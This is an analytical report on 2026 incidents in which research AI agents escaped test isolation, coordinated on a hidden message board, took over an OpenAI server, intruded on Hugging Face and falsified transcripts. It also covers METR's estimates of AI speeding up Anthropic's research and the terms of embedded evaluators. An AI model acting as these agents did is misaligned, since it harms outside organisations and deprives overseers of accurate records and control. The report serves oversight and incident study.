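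Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, the company found more runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, found no other cases. Preparing evidence for the outside review exposed a gap in the company's own list before the review had properly begun.

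METR was still investigating the Anthropic incidents in September. Anthropic had offered it all the transcripts and the chance to run the models involved. At OpenAI, METR could not run the models involved.

### How long each case stayed hidden

The dates show how much detection lag varied, even within one company.

| Case (all 2026) | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
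| OpenAI: message board in training | From 12 May | About 26 May, when a team saw an agent using it | 5 August | About 2 weeks |
| OpenAI: agents take over an internal server | 26 June | 5 July, after the server failed | Exact date unknown, 26 August at the latest | 9 days |
| OpenAI: intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert about other activity | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days for OpenAI, at most 3 for Hugging Face |
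| Anthropic: first three incidents | April for the earliest, unknown for the rest | 24 July, by a search of old transcripts | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest, unknown for the rest |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August (day unknown), while collecting transcripts for METR | 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
| AISI: unauthorised actions in its tests | 25–28 July | Unknown | 4 August | Unknown, at most 10 days |

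The lag depends on who counts as able to act. Hugging Face could protect its own systems and did so within three days. Only OpenAI could stop the agents, and they went on to attack OpenAI itself while it was still unaware. Similarly, the package that Mythos 5 published was on the public software registry for about an hour before the registry's automatic checks removed it, but Anthropic did not learn that Claude had written it until the July search. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusions.

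Two weeks is also a generous figure for the message board, since the team that saw it in May did not prompt an effective response. The table can include only cases that somebody found. Any undiscovered cases already have longer lags than most of these, so an average of the known cases would make detection look faster than it is.

Evaluators can also be slow to notice intrusions. METR (2026) disclosed that human attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The theft did not stand out because METR's normal work involves heavy use and many spurious error messages. The credits were free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it. In May an independent security researcher told METR about a flaw that exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR believes no attacker reached sensitive information in either incident.

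### What a search of old logs needs

Finding past incidents requires records that still exist and are complete enough to reconstruct events. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after three months, nobody could have found the January incident in August. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI could not restore them in the time available, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. METR also estimated that technical resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The copy of the board dated from 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control of the server to alter it. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but cannot rule it out without logs that agents cannot write to.

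Searchers also need to decide what to look for. Anthropic began by searching for internet access from sealed environments. That search would exclude AISI's case, where access was allowed but some of the actions were not. METR's general search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, but a search specifically for tampering found them. After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed millions of old training and evaluation runs and discovered that unauthorised messages between agents had become more serious during one of the training runs behind the research model. Some of that evidence had been in its logs before July, but nobody had known to search for it until the intrusion.

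Even with a good definition, a search can miss cases because it does not cover the right records or because it fails to recognise a case in the records it does cover. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because the transcripts were not on its list of records to search. METR made a similar mistake with the database behind its exposed website, which was supposed to hold no sensitive material but did. Searching the listed records more carefully would not have helped in either case. An independent source, such as network logs, can show whether the list is complete.

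Suppose that k cases remain in the records and a search has recall r, with an equal and independent chance of finding each case. The probability that it finds none of them is

(1 − r)^k

A search with 50 per cent recall would miss all of four remaining cases about 6 per cent of the time, and a search with 10 per cent recall would miss all of 28 about as often. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is therefore reassuring only to the extent that its recall is high, and the number of transcripts does not show that. One way to test recall is to check whether a search finds the known incidents again without being told where they are. Because there are only four known incidents, this would give a rough estimate, and planting additional examples would improve it.

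METR also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update. METR did not give the number of runs scanned or the scan's recall, so the statement shows only that it looked and found nothing obvious.

Finally, someone must be required to search the logs. Anthropic searched on its own initiative after a competitor's announcement, about six months after the earliest incident it found. Monthly searches would have given it several chances to find the January and April incidents before July. Legal duties to report incidents are not enough, because a company can report only what it has found. The Decoder describes a proposal from METR that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

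### How often such events occur

The incidents showed that models from two developers can break into real organisations during tests without instructions to attack them. They also showed that particular safeguards had failed, including the isolation of two test environments and the escalation of warnings at OpenAI. A single well-documented case is enough to support conclusions of this kind, but not to estimate how often such incidents happen.

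About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but their failures were not independent. The agents read the same messages, shared tools and took assignments from one another. Perhaps none of them would have attacked Hugging Face if the board had never formed. The zero-failure bound and the other formulas for counts assume independent trials, so in those formulas the intrusion is closer to one event than to 700.

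Anthropic's figures look more like a rate, with six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The total was meant to cover runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but the search later turned out to have missed some. Four of the six runs came from one scenario with an unlucky choice of company name. The chance of an intrusion may have been high in that scenario and close to zero in most of the others, so the average depends on which tests Anthropic used.

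AISI's test has a clearer denominator. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent of runs (95 per cent interval roughly 4 to 15 per cent, if the runs were independent). This rate applies to permissive cybersecurity tests with access to real external systems, conditions far from ordinary customer use.

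All these models ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI checked. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either result, and both safeguards protect products, whereas the intrusion came from research. To estimate how often research agents attack outside systems, a developer would have to count all the runs in which an agent had a real opportunity to do so, including those in which it didn't.

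## A ten-day test and an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic

In late 2026 METR also published two studies of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. For one, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 remotely for ten working days before the model's release. For the other, its staff examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks. The speed matters for safety because AI that accelerates its own development could gain dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. But the speed depends on the whole company, so a test of one model can measure it only indirectly.

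### Ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5

On 22 September METR (2026) published a summary of its test of Opus 5.5. METR wanted to know whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR gave the model five tasks through an API. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of rated arguments to test conceptual reasoning.

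Results on such tasks are good evidence of what a model could do for researchers. They are weaker evidence about the past, because the pace of Anthropic's work before September depended on how its staff used earlier models. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it for the model's system card. That system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (R&D is research and development, and RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

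Tests of this kind also become too easy as models improve. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to measure further improvement. Similarly, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that METR's tests of public models showed capabilities relevant to AI R&D getting harder to measure as well as improving.

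### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covers work from 12 August to 29 October. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, for a total of about 28 weeks of one person's work.

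The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, the processing power used to train models. It also saw records of headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and efficiency gains in training methods. It interviewed about 15 staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement that began in October.

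METR met frequently with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the company's best informed on measuring the acceleration. According to the passages of METR's report that thezvi reproduces, the researchers also collected and analysed data and commented on METR's work. Their involvement probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also gave employees of the company being assessed some influence over how METR interpreted the data.

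| | Ten-day test | Eleven-week assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would Opus 5.5 dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and had AI already done so? | How much faster are Anthropic's models improving, how much of this is due to AI, and what could stop it? |
| Access | One model, through an API | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews |
| Main method | Five tasks, alongside other evidence | Trends in benchmark scores, records of compute and staffing, interviews |
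| Estimated speed-up | At least 1.5 times, in the system card | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Could edit it, with METR's approval of the final version | Could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

### How much faster the models are improving

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

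acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast as before. If they had been gaining 10 points a year, for example, they would have gained 19 in one year at the new rate.

The interval does not cover all the uncertainty in the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

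Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reservations from METR. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the models' improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal pace look like an acceleration.

METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. It estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The range around this estimate, 1.3 to 3 times, is also a judgement, and METR doesn't say how likely the true figure is to fall within it. The estimate is of the current pace, while the index figure of 1.9 is an average over a year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within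 METR's team.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR thinks most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but considers the 80 per cent figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Taken literally, the estimates imply a more modest effect than "twice as fast". If research now moves at 2 times its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times the earlier one. AI's added help therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With the same share, the multiplier would be about 1.2 if the overall figure were 1.3, and about 2.1 if it were 3.

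Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

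A standard formula for partial speed-ups shows how large the difference can be. If a share s of a project's time is work that AI makes k times as fast, and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

If half the project's time goes on staff work and half on waiting for training runs, making the staff 12 times as productive makes the project only 1.85 times as fast. A factor of 6 would make it 1.71 times as fast, so a doubling in reported productivity from 6 to 12 would add less than a tenth to the project's speed. The poll answers could therefore be accurate without contradicting METR's estimate. They could also be wrong; METR (2026) had written in May, about its own survey, that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

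An experiment can measure a speed-up without relying on participants' own estimates of it. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task, and because it compared two models, it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. But an outside evaluator can run such an experiment without access to a developer's records.

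### Whether longer access explains the difference

Comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of access. They addressed different questions, and their estimates of "at least 1.5" and "about 2" are compatible. The longer assessment had also been under way for almost six weeks when METR published its summary of the ten-day test, so what METR had learned from it by then may have affected the ten-day test.

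The models differed as well. The Indian Express reports that the assessment covered unreleased systems codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training the last of them in September or October. Even a team with full access in early September could not have included that model's final scores. Anthropic had already published an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was 1.9, and Infobae reports that METR attributed the increase to the newer models it included. The difference is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

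Access did allow METR to include unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos, the rate of progress had not changed. This part of the benefit came from the data and did not require eleven weeks. Anthropic could have sent an evaluator the scores in an afternoon, although the evaluator would then have had less chance to ask how the company produced them. METR's finding about training compute also depended on internal figures that no test of a model could supply.

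The best evidence that assessors benefit from more time comes from METR's work on bottlenecks. METR found no sign that limits on compute, data or better algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it is still not confident in that conclusion. Its understanding of several possible limits changed more than once as it received more detailed information. If METR had stopped after two weeks, it might have published a view that it later abandoned. More time also helped at OpenAI, where METR learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified some transcripts.

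Longer access was not needed to produce a high estimate of AI's effect on researchers' output. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's public statement that it merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and calculated that AI had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. His figure also describes individual researchers, whose output can double without the company's models improving twice as fast.

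Other well-informed people had expected far less. thezvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt, who worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The internal evidence apparently led some people to change their views, but METR's final range of 1.3 to 3 is still wide. A fairer test of access would have two separate teams answer the same question about the same models on the same date, one with internal data and one without.

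### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, often with access to non-public material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) also read an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its review, published in March 2026, found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

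METR was much more critical of what Anthropic's February 2026 report said about automated R&D. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey with only 16 respondents. METR found that the survey revealed little about the overall risk, and that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative.

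METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. In this case, ordinary tests of the model supported the claim better than the company's internal survey did. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

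In August Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", though with less confidence than before, as ai.rud.is notes. Anthropic published the new risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI significantly sped up its research, but did not think it had yet doubled the pace compared with working without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

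METR could also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, so it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

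The effect of access is much easier to see here than in the comparison between the two studies, because the public and private versions covered the same company, period and question. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was clearly below a factor of 2, while METR learned that the company was unsure.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These positions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a developer reaches it while the risk is still low. The disagreement matters mainly because a company that believes it is below the threshold has less reason to prepare.

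By November, Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff quoted by thezvi, went further. She concluded from the new assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". How firmly METR's figures support this depends partly on the baseline. METR's estimate of 2 compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI, whereas the August report compared research with AI against research without it. If AI had made research 1.2 times as fast in the earlier period, the factor of about 1.7 calculated above would become 1.7 × 1.2, or about 2, relative to research without AI.

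Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement of 5 November, in which he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". The report is meant to cover the speed of progress, the company's position under its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing dangerous capabilities) and new safety and security measures. His reply does not settle whether the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

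### What a reader can conclude from a redacted report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the eleven-week assessment. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive, and argued that they could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

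The safety argument is reasonable, because a detailed account of which methods made research faster would help a competitor speed up its own. But that account would have just as much commercial value, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the redaction was for safety. The redactions also affect some of METR's findings more than others. Readers can see the index estimate, its interval and several alternative results, and can form a view on how robust the estimate is. They have much less evidence for judging whether AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, because Anthropic most wanted to protect evidence about causes. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

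For those findings, the published report is mainly expert testimony. Readers learn what METR believes after seeing the evidence, and how much weight this deserves depends on METR's competence and independence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same evidence could therefore have reached a noticeably different figure. METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3, and someone who cannot see the evidence should be less certain than METR.

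thezvi takes the redactions to imply that the public report contains only the presentable part of a stronger case. This may be right, but the ambiguity that METR describes is a reason for caution. Hidden evidence can be the most informative available and still not be conclusive.

METR's right to disclose redactions limited the damage. It published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the index was METR's main reason for its conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with many of the findings adds a little support, since McCandlish could see the data, but he is not disinterested. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, while evidence that the company had crossed a safety threshold might worry them,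 so it is hard to say how its interests might bias him.

Even if the full report isn't published, a second evaluator or a government body could check METR's judgement by reading it in confidence, without giving competitors the details. thezvi argues that Congress should ask to see the report and subpoena Anthropic to get it.

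## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, while METR was still assessing the speed of research at Anthropic, six of its staff took up a separate, broader role there as embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations.

Both programmes stem from promises the two chief executives made in September, after the Hugging Face intrusion. Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host an outside review team with "ongoing access". According to Charnock and colleagues, the team would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said on 12 September that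 OpenAI would follow Anthropic. He promised "employee-like access", and critics have since held OpenAI to that phrase.

Publication rights took longer to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. In an earlier case, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post about the results.

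### METR and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced METR's new role on 15 October, along with a plan for three tiers of access. According to Reuters, evaluators at the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these publicly. The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-level access. So far, METR is the only evaluator at that tier.

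SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic says it keeps approval rights over new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. This should prevent some factual errors, but SecureBio is in an awkward position because it is judging the work of the company that will decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

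METR's six staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can say publicly what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the redactions.

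METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the models' internal design). Without customer data, it cannot check for itself how Claude behaves when customers use it. METR's evidence should be strongest on how Anthropic trains its models and uses them internally.

### Four narrower assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. The most detailed terms are those of Apollo Research, which thezvi quotes at length. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and look for subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. They will assess four claims:

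- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Models do not turn to subversion even under demanding tests and red teaming.
- No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning could be detected.

The claim about detectable reasoning affects how strong the others are. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable signs, finding no attempts in a search of internal use would prove little. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

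Apollo can examine code, training data, records of some training runs and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may find it hard to tell whether a stated security reason is genuine.

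The rules on talking to staff are even stricter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

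Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that reviewers routinely skip one type of alert at weekends. If the system logs each review, Apollo can check the claim against the logs and publish it. If it doesn't, and OpenAI won't attest to the claim, readers will learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but perhaps not what. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also excludes some of the unwritten practices that interviews are useful for finding.

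METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this work is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but its scope is still under discussion.

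Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would cover how test results influence release decisions. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models to help OpenAI debug its training. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience. Goodfire's work is therefore mainly technical help rather than assurance, which has to reach someone outside the company.

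The table compares the agreements with the widest access at each company with what the chief executives and their companies said in September.

| | September pledges | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing (Amodei) | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access to systems | Comparable to internal risk assessors' (Amodei); "employee-like" (Altman) | Roughly that of internal risk assessors | Material relevant to four claims, for agreed models and periods |
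| Access to staff | Broadly similar to internal risk assessors' (Amodei) | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Excluded material | | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | Key findings "without editorial control" (Amodei); "editorial independence" (OpenAI) | No approval needed | Apollo publishes its own conclusions in two reports |
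| Redactions | Sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable (Amodei) | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

Anthropic has largely kept Amodei's promise, though only for METR, and OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the assignments addresses what he considers an embedded evaluator's main task, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

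OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. One advantage of the narrow scope is that Apollo has stated its four claims in advance, so readers will be able to see which ones it supported, rejected or could not assess.

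### Why an evaluator might stay

Charnock and colleagues argue for permanent assessment partly because evaluators take time to learn how a developer's systems fit together. Some faults are obvious only to people with that knowledge. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is good evidence for working inside the company but weaker evidence for staying permanently, because three weeks were enough to find those weaknesses.

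A permanent team could also investigate an incident sooner, because it would already have contracts, permissions and working knowledge. After OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, METR's investigators took nine days to arrive and 26 to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. An embedded team might have started the same day, although OpenAI staff would still have had to find and extract the transcripts.

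Staying also lets evaluators check repairs. An evaluator who leaves after reporting a weakness may see the fix announced but not learn whether it still works after the model, tools or staff change. Waymo's repeated school bus violations show why a fix needs checking even after the company declares it complete. A permanent team can rerun the same test as the system changes, without repeating preparations such as vetting, equipment and legal agreements for each visit.

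OpenAI's pilots will provide little of this unless the company extends them. Apollo's team will leave after four months, about when it knows the systems best. A further agreement could bring the same people back, but a developer could then see what they wrote before deciding whether to invite them again.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend that a permanent team examine, at a minimum, how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, how permissions and security controls limit those agents, and whether the models are aligned. They say evaluators should have the same access as staff who do similar work, and should receive any further information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing.

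As announced, OpenAI's four assignments cover alignment and some monitoring. None focuses on agents' permissions and security controls, although those controls failed in July. At Anthropic, METR's access appears wide enough for all of these areas, but six people will have to choose among them.

Under the recommendations, evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every three months and state whether any redactions affect its conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would publish a list of the evaluators' recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out and its reasons for rejecting the rest.

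Without such a procedure, a permanent team could keep finding the same weakness while nobody was obliged to act on it. In May and June, OpenAI staff noticed warnings but the people responsible did not understand their importance, which suggests that this is a real danger. Charnock and colleagues would eventually let evaluators take the most serious cases to a government body, but they expect this to be difficult while hosting evaluators remains voluntary.

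### Few evaluators, chosen by the companies

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He prefers the arrangement to none, but expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

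The arithmetic supports his concern. Six people working full time for three months provide 78 weeks of work. If they divided it equally among the three areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend, each area would get 26 weeks. METR spent about 28 weeks of work on one group of related questions in its assessment of research speed, and was still unsure of some answers.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations are qualified to do this work. They expect demand to lead more organisations to become qualified, and suggest that several share the work and use standard contracts. Money is already available, since METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. Experienced people are harder to find quickly. Until there are more of them, the best remedy is for each report to list what the team did not examine, so that readers don't assume those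 areas are safe.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A developer that dislikes a report could invite a less critical evaluator next time.

Payment would increase that pressure, and METR has a general policy of refusing it, according to its *Featured Research*. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have no significant commercial ties to the developer, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose other conflicts of interest. These conditions will not be easy for every partner of the two companies to meet. Faculty, which is developing an evaluation programme with Anthropic, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than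 $5 billion, but Goodfire turned down the approach.

Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer's willingness to keep giving it access, and METR kept this in mind while writing its Hugging Face report. Fixed terms can protect an evaluator's access and editorial control during an assessment, but they do not oblige the developer to renew that access afterwards.

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of resident examiners in large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps staff permanently at banks with assets of more than $500 billion. METR's daily work resembles the examiners' more closely than its powers do. Federal law lets these examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Federal rules also require nuclear plants to give resident inspectors the same access as regular employees. A bank or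 power company that dislikes the findings cannot end the inspections, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI host their evaluators by choice.

Letting the inspected party choose its inspectors need not ruin an inspection if that party has a firm duty to accept one. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a government's consent to each inspector it assigns there, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a government that rejects one inspector must still accept inspections. AI developers have no comparable duty to accept embedded evaluators.

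Evaluators may also soften their judgement as they get to know the people they assess, whom they eat with, rely on for help and may hope to work for later. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating staff, having colleagues outside the company review the findings, and requiring a break before an evaluator joins a developer. Some senior US bank examiners must similarly wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

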